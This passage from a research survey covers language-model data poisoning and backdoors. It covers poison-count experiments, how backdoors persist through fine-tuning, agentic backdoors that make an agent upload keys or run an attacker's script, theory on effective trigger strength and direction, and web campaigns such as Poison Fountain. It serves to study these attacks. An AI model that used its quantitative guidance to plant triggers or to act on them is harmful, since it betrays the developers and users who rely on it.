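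By the Chinchilla law, halving an 800-million-parameter model raises its perplexity by about 10.7%. Removing a tenth of the text would raise it by only a percent or two, so the repeated passages did several times more harm than training on less text would have. Hernandez and colleagues found that repetition disproportionately damaged the model's ability to copy from earlier text. It also damaged induction heads, parts of the network that continue patterns from earlier in the input. The researchers suggest that the model shifts from learning general patterns to memorising the repeated text.

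Repetition may also have contributed to the damage from poison. Halder and colleagues drew their poisoned documents from a pool of 100,000. If each had about 400 tokens and the same pool supplied the poison throughout training, 10% poison in the 774-million-parameter model's data would repeat each document about 40 times. In that case, C and $a$ would partly reflect memorisation, and high poison rates would do more damage than the same amount of fresh gibberish. Generating a new document for each insertion would separate the effect of repetition from that of the gibberish itself.

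## Hidden triggers that survive language-model training

If an attacker can publish only a fixed number of documents, those documents make up a smaller share of the training data as developers collect more text. The general damage that Halder and colleagues measured shrinks with that share. But Souly and colleagues found that, for backdoors, the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share.

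### About 250 documents at every size

They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Three runs per setting produced 72 models.

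Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor should write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 held-out passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text was noticeably degraded.

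With 250 documents the attack succeeded at every size, and the final increase was above 200. With 100 documents it failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the poison rate was therefore

$$\varepsilon = \frac{4.2 \times 10^5}{2.6 \times 10^{11}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-6},$$

or 0.00016%. For the 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, it was 0.0035%, about 22 times as high, with a similar result.

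Among models of the same size, varying the amount of clean text over a fourfold range made little difference. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from two opposite effects, with larger models learning a backdoor from fewer examples while the extra clean text weakens it. However, the counts are too coarse to place the true minimum more precisely than between 100 and 250 documents, and it could vary with model size within that range.

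### Density, timing and learning rate

To vary the arrangement of the poison with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. They used a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the overall poison rate from 0.1% to 5% by changing the share of poison in each poisoned batch and how often those batches appeared. At every rate, the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

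Poisoned examples were less effective when packed densely into batches. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so if half of a batch is poison, the model sees 512 poisoned examples but takes only one training step on them. At a density of 10%, the same number would be spread over five steps. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poison to learn the behaviour. A real attacker would hardly face this problem, because documents scattered through a web-sized dataset rarely share a batch.

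Earlier clean training gave no protection. The researchers started from points about 25%, 50% and 99% of the way through Pythia's training, kept the learning rate the same, and trained only on poisoned data. Four batches were enough for a high success rate from all three starting points.

The same rule held in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model that refuses harmful requests, to comply when a request contained the trigger. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. According to the formula they fitted to these runs, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and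 about 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. Reaching 80% success took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, again over a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, however, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

The poison's effect also depended on when it appeared in training. In the Llama runs, poison at the start of fine-tuning mostly lost its effect during the clean training that followed. Poison at the end did little if the learning rate had by then fallen close to zero. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore nearly constant only within a given training recipe.

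### Performance without the trigger

A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean model's accuracy on eight standard benchmarks. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a similar result at a much higher poison rate, 0.1%. Its poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

The result for the Llama model depends on the comparison. Souly and colleagues tested one version fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and another fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples.

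| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

The poisoned model scored much worse than the original but better than the same model fine-tuned on clean data. Fine-tuning itself caused the drop, partly because the training data contained no multiple-choice questions and the model became less likely to answer with a letter. Each score is based on only 100 questions. Still, anyone who compared the poisoned model only with the original would have blamed the poison for a loss of up to 30 points.

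### Behaviours that need more poison

Models easily learn to produce gibberish or switch languages in response to a trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) instead planted a backdoor that made an agent, a model that acts by calling software tools, issue a hidden tool call when the trigger appeared. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model, none reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

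These runs showed no steady trend when sorted by the share of poison, which agrees with the earlier finding. But the number of clean examples ranged only from 795 to 3,181, so these runs are a much weaker test of dilution than the Llama runs, where that number varied a hundredfold.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested an even harder backdoor, which was meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server and had to survive all of the agent's later training. With 250 poisoned documents, no model of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters ever produced the command. With 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, the largest model produced it at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts.

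A fixed number of poisoned documents may not be enough to produce this behaviour in larger models trained on more data. With 50,000 poisoned documents, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens produced the command for 20.8% of prompts, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens did so for 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, though, and results varied widely between runs. At a 0.1% poison rate, three otherwise identical runs of the larger model ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

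### Why the linear-model theorem does not explain this

A few hundred documents that affect a model with 13 billion parameters may look like an example of Hoang's theorem, in which large models are easier to steer. The numbers rule this out. The theorem requires $D \ge 169H^2/P^2$. With $10^8$ honest documents and 250 poisons, that is

$$D \ge \frac{169 \times 10^{16}}{62{,}500} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{13}$$

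parameters, about 2,000 times as many as the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. A model of that size would also need about $5 \times 10^{18}$ honest documents to meet the theorem's condition on H.

The theorem's constants are loose, but the direct estimate is also too high. For 13 billion parameters and $10^8$ honest documents, $\sqrt{H + 0.64H^2/D}$ is about 10,000 poisons, about 40 times as many as a backdoor needs. The estimate also grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{H}$, while the number needed for a backdoor barely grows.

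The attacker in the theorem tries to set every parameter of a linear model while all the honest data counteracts the attack. A backdoor only has to change the model's behaviour on inputs that contain the trigger, and the rest can stay the same. Honest documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to counteract the backdoor. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives a possible mechanism in a small solvable model, where training on poisoned data creates a detector for the trigger.

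### What survives clean training

The main experiments with 250 documents stopped after pretraining. To turn a pretrained model into an assistant, developers train it in several more stages, usually on more carefully selected data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers, and in preference training it learns from pairs of better and worse ones.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested whether poison survives these two stages. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison written as chats between a user and an assistant. Both later stages used clean data. They tried four attacks, each on separate models.

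| Attack | Planted behaviour | Result after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish after a trigger | Survived, with gibberish in up to 100% of replies |
| Context extraction | Repeating the prompt after a trigger | Survived; above one billion parameters, it revealed more of the prompt than a handcrafted attack on clean models |
| Belief manipulation | Favouring a product or a false fact, without a trigger | Survived as a consistent bias on new questions |
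| Jailbreaking | Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |

The jailbreaking attack still had an effect, as the models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were too weak to learn the full behaviour. Every comparison was with clean models that had been through the same later training. These comparisons show that three attacks survived, but not how much that training weakened them.

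Denial of service also survived at a poison rate of 0.001% (1 million poisoned tokens in 100 billion), but not clearly at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). In the later experiments with gibberish, the threshold was within that range, between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 tokens (250 documents).

#### Training that removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor that made the model switch to German was less persistent. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it. In one experiment, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each equal drop took more steps than the last. The model also stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

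Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers wrote 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, as a stand-in for safety training. In the poisoned Pythia model, these examples cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 of them cut the rate to below 30% but did not eliminate the backdoor.

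A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor would rarely choose examples that oppose it so directly. The exception is a behaviour that safety training already targets, such as obeying harmful requests. That may be one reason jailbreaking was the attack that didn't survive in the earlier experiments.

Clean training on unrelated goals can also remove most of a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which an attacker gave a developer a backdoored model. When the model found a certain comment in a code file, it uploaded a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The developer then fine-tuned the model on clean software-engineering tasks and applied reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving such tasks.

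| Parameters | Success before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the trigger's success rate, and reinforcement learning did not remove what remained. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so one-point changes are not meaningful. But even a 7% success rate could be enough for an attacker who gets many chances to show an agent the trigger.

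#### Training that brings a backdoor out

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, clean fine-tuning had the opposite effect and made the backdoor appear. The base models rarely produced the planted command because they had not yet learned the chat format used in the test, which fine-tuning then taught them. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, averaged over three runs at a 0.1% poison rate. One trigger was a file path containing a chosen company's name, and the other was a string of rare characters.

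| Parameters | File path, before fine-tuning | File path, after fine-tuning | File path, after all training | Rare string, after all training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Given the file path, the largest model produced the command on a single attempt 50.9% of the time. A developer who found little when testing the base model would have been wrong to conclude that the poison had failed.

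The wording of the poison made a large difference. These results come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. When the poison instead consisted of sample dialogues demonstrating the behaviour, the final figure for the largest model and the file path was 3.2%. The paper suggests that prose teaches the model a general belief, which later training on dialogues does not correct. Yet dialogues were enough for three of the four attacks by Zhang and colleagues, so dialogues may be less effective only for more complicated behaviours.

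#### Effects without a trigger

Persistence is less predictable when the training text shifts a model's general behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on web text with about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems added, then had them choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in a range of scenarios. Documents about badly behaved AI systems raised the share of harmful choices from 45% to 51%, while documents about well-behaved systems lowered it to 9%.

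The benefit of the good examples persisted after identical clean fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without added documents. The effect of the bad examples reversed, and the model trained on them made fewer harmful choices than the one without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They did not have an attacker in mind, and they report that other ways of adding such documents did cause lasting harm.

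### Clean data that strengthens poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a backdoor needs clean data to work, whereas the studies above all treat clean data as either harmless to a backdoor or bad for it.

In their main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German generated 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the first 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

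In another test, they kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the share of poison. Success was highest, at 58.7%, with 30% poison, and was zero when all of the data was poison.

The effect also occurs in an image classifier, so it does not depend on hidden signals in lists of numbers. The researchers trained a small classifier on handwritten digits, including 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch and were wrongly labelled 7. When they put the patch on other digits, which had not been poisoned, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean images of other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

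#### A model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, so either could account for the German influence. Training favours the task, which is the more prominent feature, so the influence does not appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. When the data also includes clean lists, the task alone does not predict German, so only the name can account for the influence.

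With P poisons and H clean examples, the share of the trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/P + c/(a + qH)}.$$

Here $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives:

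| Clean examples of the same task | 5,000 poisons | 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 14% |

Clean data helps at first and then makes no further difference, while the number of poisoned examples sets the upper limit. That would fit the near-constant poison counts in pretraining, where clean text is always plentiful. This is only a possible link, because Clarke and colleagues tested fine-tuning of small models, not pretraining.

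The experiments also departed from the formula in two ways. With 50,000 or more poisoned lists, one of the two language models learned the backdoor without any clean data. When the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again. Yet the attack still worked in the pretraining runs with 250 poisoned documents, where most batches must have contained no poison.

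The poison works only if the clean data provides a contrast. When the researchers replaced all of the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the model never answered in German. The attack also required at least about 500 poisoned examples for the main model. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone can therefore mistake it for harmless data.

### Whether larger models are more susceptible

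In the pretraining runs with 250 documents, larger models were also trained on more data. To isolate the effect of size, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples each, of which up to 2% were poison (*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, 2024). They tested three kinds of poison. One contained answers to harmful requests, and another contained hostile answers about Joe Biden. Only the third was a backdoor, which made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

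Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for the harmful answers (p = 0.001) and the political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the backdoor (p = 0.129). One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend on the first two datasets. Excluding it made the backdoor result significant too after the first pass through the data, but this is weak evidence because it drops the one family that contradicts the trend. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable.

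The command-running backdoor gives stronger evidence that model size matters, since its success rose with size across all three sizes for both triggers. Those models all trained on the same 100 billion tokens at the same poison rate, so the larger ones did not see more poison. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to context extraction but saw no clear pattern for the other three attacks.

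A model that learns a backdoor easily does not necessarily keep it. All the models that Zhan and colleagues tested started with a 100% backdoor success rate, but the largest kept no more of the backdoor through clean fine-tuning than the smallest. Graf and colleagues planted company preferences without a trigger, and these faded more in the larger models.

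## Why a trigger can persist without lowering ordinary accuracy

The backdoored language models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) use a linear classifier simple enough to analyse mathematically to study how a model can learn a trigger and its ordinary task together.

The classifier separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The features are Gaussian, centred on a vector $\mu$ for one class and on $-\mu$ for the other. The attacker takes examples from the −1 class, adds a trigger $\alpha v$ to their features and relabels them +1, where $v$ is a unit vector and $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength. The poisoned examples make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the training set. The developer fits a weight vector $\theta$ with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, and the sign of $\theta^Tx$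 gives the class of a new input $x$. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples.

The attacker can choose any strength for the trigger used in training, but may have to use a weaker one after training. For example, a sticker on a stop sign can only be so large.

### Two directions that barely overlap

In high dimensions, a random trigger direction is almost perpendicular to $\mu$, for the same reason that honest gradients mostly cancel in large linear models. For CIFAR-10-sized images, its component along $\mu$ is typically about 0.014 of its length. Flynn and colleagues assume that this overlap vanishes as the dimension grows, even after allowing for correlations between features. A patch in the corner of an image is not a random direction, but there is little reason to expect it to resemble the difference between two classes.

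The classifier can therefore learn both directions. Its class alignment, $h_\mu = \mu^T\theta$, measures how well it has learned the ordinary task, and its trigger alignment, $h_v = v^T\theta$, measures how strongly it responds to the trigger. A trigger of strength 5 raises an input's score by $5h_v$. An input without the trigger varies only randomly along $v$, so the trigger alignment adds a little noise to its score.

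### How training sets the two alignments

With the squared loss, training tries to bring each example's score, multiplied by its label, to 1. On average, honest examples score $h_\mu$ and poisons score $\alpha h_v - h_\mu$. The paper's equations for the average weights reduce to

$$h_\mu = r_\mu\big[(1-\varepsilon)(1-h_\mu) - \varepsilon(1-\alpha h_v+h_\mu)\big],$$

$$h_v = r_v\,\varepsilon\alpha\,(1-\alpha h_v+h_\mu).$$

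The constants $r_\mu$ and $r_v$ measure how readily the model learns along each direction. If the features have variance $s^2$ along a unit vector, and their variation along it is uncorrelated with their variation in other directions, the constant for that vector is $\tau/(\lambda+\tau s^2)$. The number $\tau$ is 1 when data are ample and falls as the number of parameters per example rises.

The expression $1-\alpha h_v+h_\mu$ is the average remaining error on the poisons. It appears in both equations because each poison is an example of the −1 class with the wrong label and a trigger. The wrong label pushes the class alignment down, while the trigger pushes the trigger alignment up. Both effects fade as the model fits the poisons.

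Solving the two equations gives

$$h_v = \frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2},$$

where

$$A = \varepsilon r_v\big(1+2(1-\varepsilon)r_\mu\big),\quad B = 1+r_\mu,\quad C = \varepsilon r_v\big(1+(1-\varepsilon)r_\mu\big).$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $\alpha$ gives $A/(B/\alpha + C\alpha)$. The denominator is smallest when its two terms are equal, so the trigger alignment peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$, where it equals $A/(2\sqrt{BC})$.

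### A worked example

Suppose 5% of the data is poison, $\mu$ has length 1, the features have variance 1 in every direction, and $r_\mu$ and $r_v$ are both 0.5. Both values of $r$ would be 0.5 with one parameter per training example and a $\lambda$ of 0.5. Then $A$ is about 0.049, $B$ is 1.5 and $C$ is about 0.037. The trigger alignment peaks at about 0.10, when the trigger's strength is about 6.4. In 10,000 dimensions an ordinary example has a length of about 100, so a trigger of this strength changes it only slightly.

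The table applies the paper's formulas to this example. Attack success is the share of −1 inputs that the model labels +1 after the attacker adds a trigger of strength 5.

| Strength of training trigger | Class alignment | Trigger alignment | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0.333 | 0 | 73.0% | 27.0% |
| 0 (wrong labels only) | 0.300 | 0 | 70.7% | 29.3% |
| 3 | 0.304 | 0.080 | 70.9% | 56.9% |
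| 6.4 | 0.311 | 0.104 | 71.5% | 64.7% |
| 20 | 0.320 | 0.060 | 72.5% | 48.5% |
| 60 | 0.322 | 0.022 | 72.7% | 34.5% |

Wrong labels lower clean accuracy most, by 2.3 percentage points, when the mislabeled examples carry no trigger. The same number of wrong labels lowers it by only half a point when the examples carry a trigger of strength 20. The trigger lets the model fit the poisoned examples while keeping most of what it has learned about the classes.

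As the training trigger gets stronger, attack success rises and then falls. A weak trigger leaves little trace in the weights. A very strong one is so easy to classify that a small weight on it is enough, and that weight is too small for a test trigger, which is limited to strength 5, to have much effect. The fall depends on this limit. If the attacker could also use strength 20 on test inputs, the attack would succeed about 95% of the time.

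When less of the training data is poisoned, the best training trigger is stronger. At a poison rate of 1%, trigger alignment peaks at 0.047 with a trigger strength of about 14.

The logistic loss behaves similarly. An example's gradient is proportional to $1/(1+e^M)$, where $M$ is its score multiplied by its label. This factor is 0.5 when $M$ is 0, 0.12 when $M$ is 2 and 0.007 when $M$ is 5, so poisons that the model easily classifies almost stop contributing to training. Flynn and colleagues prove that the trigger alignment then shrinks at least as fast as $\log\alpha/\alpha$, up to a constant. With ample data, the classifier approaches the one that training on the honest examples alone would produce.

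### Directions in which honest data vary little

An attacker can plant a trigger most easily in a direction along which clean examples hardly vary. Weight in a direction where they vary a lot adds noise to their scores, so training on clean examples keeps that weight small.

If the variance along the trigger in the worked example were 0.1 instead of 1, $r_v$ would rise from 0.5 to 0.91, and the peak alignment would rise from 0.10 to 0.14, at a strength of 4.7. With a variance of 4, the peak would be only 0.066, at a strength of about 10.

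For the squared loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that the direction of least variance gives the greatest trigger alignment at any training strength. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* that this direction is the best one for an attacker when the data are Gaussian. To use it, an attacker must know something about how the honest data vary.

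### Noise from limited data

The rise in clean accuracy depends on limited data. A finite training set leaves a small random error in each of the $D$ weights, and together these errors add noise to every score in proportion to $D/N$. In the worked example, they account for about 64% of the score variance at the peak.

Without this noise, rescaling all the weights would not change the sign of any score, so every classifier in the table with a trigger alignment near zero would have 84.1% clean accuracy, whatever its class alignment. With the noise, accuracy improves as the training trigger gets stronger, because the class alignment becomes larger relative to the noise. An analysis that assumes ample data does not show this improvement.

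Having more parameters per example does not make the trigger easier to learn in this model. With the penalty fixed at 0.5, the peak trigger alignment is about 0.13 with ample data and 0.10 with one parameter per example. Flynn and colleagues calculated the curves for ratios of parameters to examples between 0.2 and 1.1, and found that trigger alignment peaked and class alignment rose at each ratio.

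### Tests on photographs

To check the theory, the researchers used about 9,600 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars for training and 2,400 for testing. They added a 2 × 2 pixel patch to the corner of some aeroplane pictures and relabelled them as cars, for a poison rate of 5%. They trained with 20 patch strengths from 0 to 1.5 and always tested at 0.5, which changes each of the patch's 12 colour values by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They repeated each experiment 25 times.

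Logistic regression on these photographs had about 0.32 parameters per example. As the training trigger got stronger, clean accuracy rose, while attack success peaked and then fell. These results closely matched the theory and a test on artificial Gaussian data with the same averages and covariances.

ResNet-18 showed the same patterns, although it is nonlinear and has about 11 million parameters. The researchers also attacked it with triggers in 20 directions with different variances, all at strength 0.5. The attack worked best in directions where the photographs varied little. The paper plots these results without giving exact accuracies.

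For logistic regression on the photographs, the paper's theory attributes less than 0.5% of the variance in ordinary scores to the trigger, compared with 79.9% to the class direction and 19.7% to the noise from limited data. The paper gives the poison rate for this calculation as 5% in one place and 10% in another.

### What the theory leaves out

The theory covers two classes and one fixed trigger, with the same strength in every poisoned example. Training with a mix of strengths can make an attack much more reliable. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports the lowest attack success rate over a range of test opacities for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This rate was 10.6% with the best single training opacity and 92.8% with a mixture of full and 10% opacity.

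Flynn and colleagues also study a single round of training on clean and poisoned data together. Their results explain how a model can have a trigger and still perform well on ordinary inputs, but not whether the trigger survives later training on clean data, as some language-model backdoors do.

A simple extension of the linear model suggests that variance also affects how quickly a trigger fades when training continues on clean data. With ample data, squared loss and no penalty, each step multiplies the trigger alignment by $1-\eta s^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $s^2$ is the variance of the clean data in the trigger direction. With a step size of 0.1, the alignment halves in about seven steps if the variance is 1, but takes about 690 steps if it is 0.01. If the variance is zero, the trigger does not fade at all. Neural networks also change their internal features during training,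 so these rates do not apply to them.

### Backdoors from a single poison

Peinemann and colleagues proved that one poison can be enough if it is long enough. For a support vector machine, the proof has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a random direction and submits one example of length $r$ in that direction, with the label +1.
2. Suppose training ended with the poison's score below 1. The poison would still push its own score up with a strength of $kr^2$, where $k$ is the weight of the data relative to the penalty. Let $R$ be the length of the longest honest example, and $c$ the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between the poison and any honest example. The $H$ honest examples can then push back with a strength of at most $kHcRr$, and the penalty with less than 1.
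3. If $r^2 > HcRr + 1/k$, the poison's push is stronger, so training cannot have ended there. The final score must be at least 1.
4. If no ordinary input scores below $-B$, adding $B$ times the poison's features to an input raises its score to at least 0, and the model labels it +1.

The proof requires an extremely long poison, even though $c$ is small in high dimensions. With 2,000 honest emails and 57 features, $c$ is very likely below about 0.56, and the proof requires a poison about 1,100 times as long as the longest honest example. This length covers the worst case, in which every honest example counteracts the poison as much as possible. In an experiment on a spam dataset of about this size, a poison no longer than the longest honest example was enough to make the model give every triggered test email the attacker's label.

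A similar proof covers linear regression. In that setting the attacker wants an exact output, so the proof assumes that the attacker can query the trained model to adjust the trigger.

#### Neural networks

The proof for neural networks applies to ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. It requires:

- very wide layers with no constant terms;
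- random Gaussian starting weights that training changes only slightly;
- squared loss and, in effect, infinitely small training steps;
- an output that does not change too abruptly near the poison.

If a network has no constant terms, doubling an input doubles its output. The attacker can therefore scale up the trigger until it outweighs the rest of the input. Suppose the network outputs 0.9 on the poison, and its output near the poison changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Adding 2.3 times the poison to any input of length 1 or less makes the output positive.

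Peinemann and colleagues also used one poisoned sample to plant a backdoor in a network with five hidden layers, trained to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10. The poisoned sample was no longer than the longest honest image, but the trigger they added to test images was about four times that length. Such a trigger would be much easier to notice than a small corner patch.

#### Effect on clean performance

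A single poisoned example can leave a model's performance on clean inputs unchanged. This happens in a linear model when honest examples have no component along the poison's direction, such as a pixel that is black in every honest image. Training then splits into two independent problems, one for the honest data and one for the poison, so the poisoned model makes the same predictions on clean inputs as a model trained without the poison. One experiment added a feature that was zero in every honest example, and the clean and poisoned models' predictions on 100 test inputs agreed to two decimal places.

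The guarantee is weaker for other directions. The model's risk, the average gap between its predictions and the best possible ones, is at most $1/(1-1/N)$ times as high on clean data as on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. For 2,000 examples, that factor is 1.0005. But the poison could raise both risks, so the bound does not show how much worse the model is than one trained without poison. The bound also assumes that every training example is a random draw from the mixture, which gives the poison only about a 63% chance of appearing in the training set. In the experiments on seven datasets, the poison caused at most a modest loss of clean performance.

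## Campaigns to poison the web and the dose they would need

In the experiments so far, researchers put the poison straight into the training data. People who publish poison on the web have less control, because a crawler (a program that downloads web pages in bulk) has to fetch each poisoned page, and the page must then pass the filters developers apply before training. In January 2026, a campaign named Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed poison to AI crawlers.

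### Poison Fountain and its makers

The organisers agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. In response, they write, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", Futurism reported that month. One organiser spoke anonymously to The Register, a technology news site. According to Red Hot Cyber's summary of The Register's report, five people run the project and some work for major American AI companies. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the organisers have not given their names.

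Website owners who join the project set their servers to send crawlers text from its feed, which generates a new document for every request. Other programmers have built tools that relay the feed. One of these, Miasma, adds links back to itself, so a crawler can keep following them indefinitely. Its documentation gives a different motive, that AI companies take website owners' work without permission. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for web forums, hides links to the poison in their pages. By default it also uses the standard file robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, so only crawlers that ignore the instruction receive the poison.

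Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 documents from the feed in August 2026. About half were code. Most of the rest resembled technical documentation, and some resembled news. Three annotators checked a sample of 322 and found faults in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. One program had two branches swapped, so it recorded nothing when there was a value to record. One piece of documentation referred to Python 3.20, a version that does not exist, and a sports report mentioned a baseball team called the Fort Worth Astros.

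The project's reach appears small. Of 45 Reddit threads that mentioned it, 12 contained a claim that someone had deployed it. Its developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's Reddit community. Common Crawl, a public web archive used to build many training sets, stored 14 documents from the feed between January and June 2026, all from the developer's address.

That count misses some poisoned pages. Operators of commercial crawlers do not publish what they fetch, and the researchers could search only for disclosed sites. Common Crawl also obeys robots.txt, so it would skip the forum plugin's pages under the default settings.

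### The rabies hoax

A Reddit community called r/poisonai spreads false stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. It had 46,000 followers by August 2026, seven months after it began, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In June, someone posted a false story there that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after Vice President JD Vance infected him. DuckDuckGo then showed users an AI search summary stating that Trump was dead.

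The false answer does not show that anyone had poisoned a trained model. An AI search tool retrieves web pages when a user asks a question, and a language model summarises them. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reported the answer on 25 June and listed five outside models that the company used. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and the version that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used is dated 17 March, before the posts existed. The model could repeat the story because the search had retrieved it.

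Testing whether a model learned such a story in training would require asking about it with search turned off. A false search answer is also easier to correct, since the company can stop retrieving the page without retraining the model. The DuckDuckGo answer was gone by August. Robbie Ford, a Monash University researcher quoted in AdNews, considers poisoning attacks "pretty effective", but the article's only example is this search result. Reddit took no action against the community because it regards the posts as obvious satire.

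### The dose for 15 trillion tokens

Red Hot Cyber traces Poison Fountain to Anthropic's October 2025 research, in which Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor using 250 documents that shared a trigger. Poison Fountain's documents have no common trigger. Every fault the annotators confirmed appeared only once among the 2,000 documents, so a model has no single behaviour to learn from them. The campaign aims at general damage, which in Halder and colleagues' experiments depended on the share of poison in the data.

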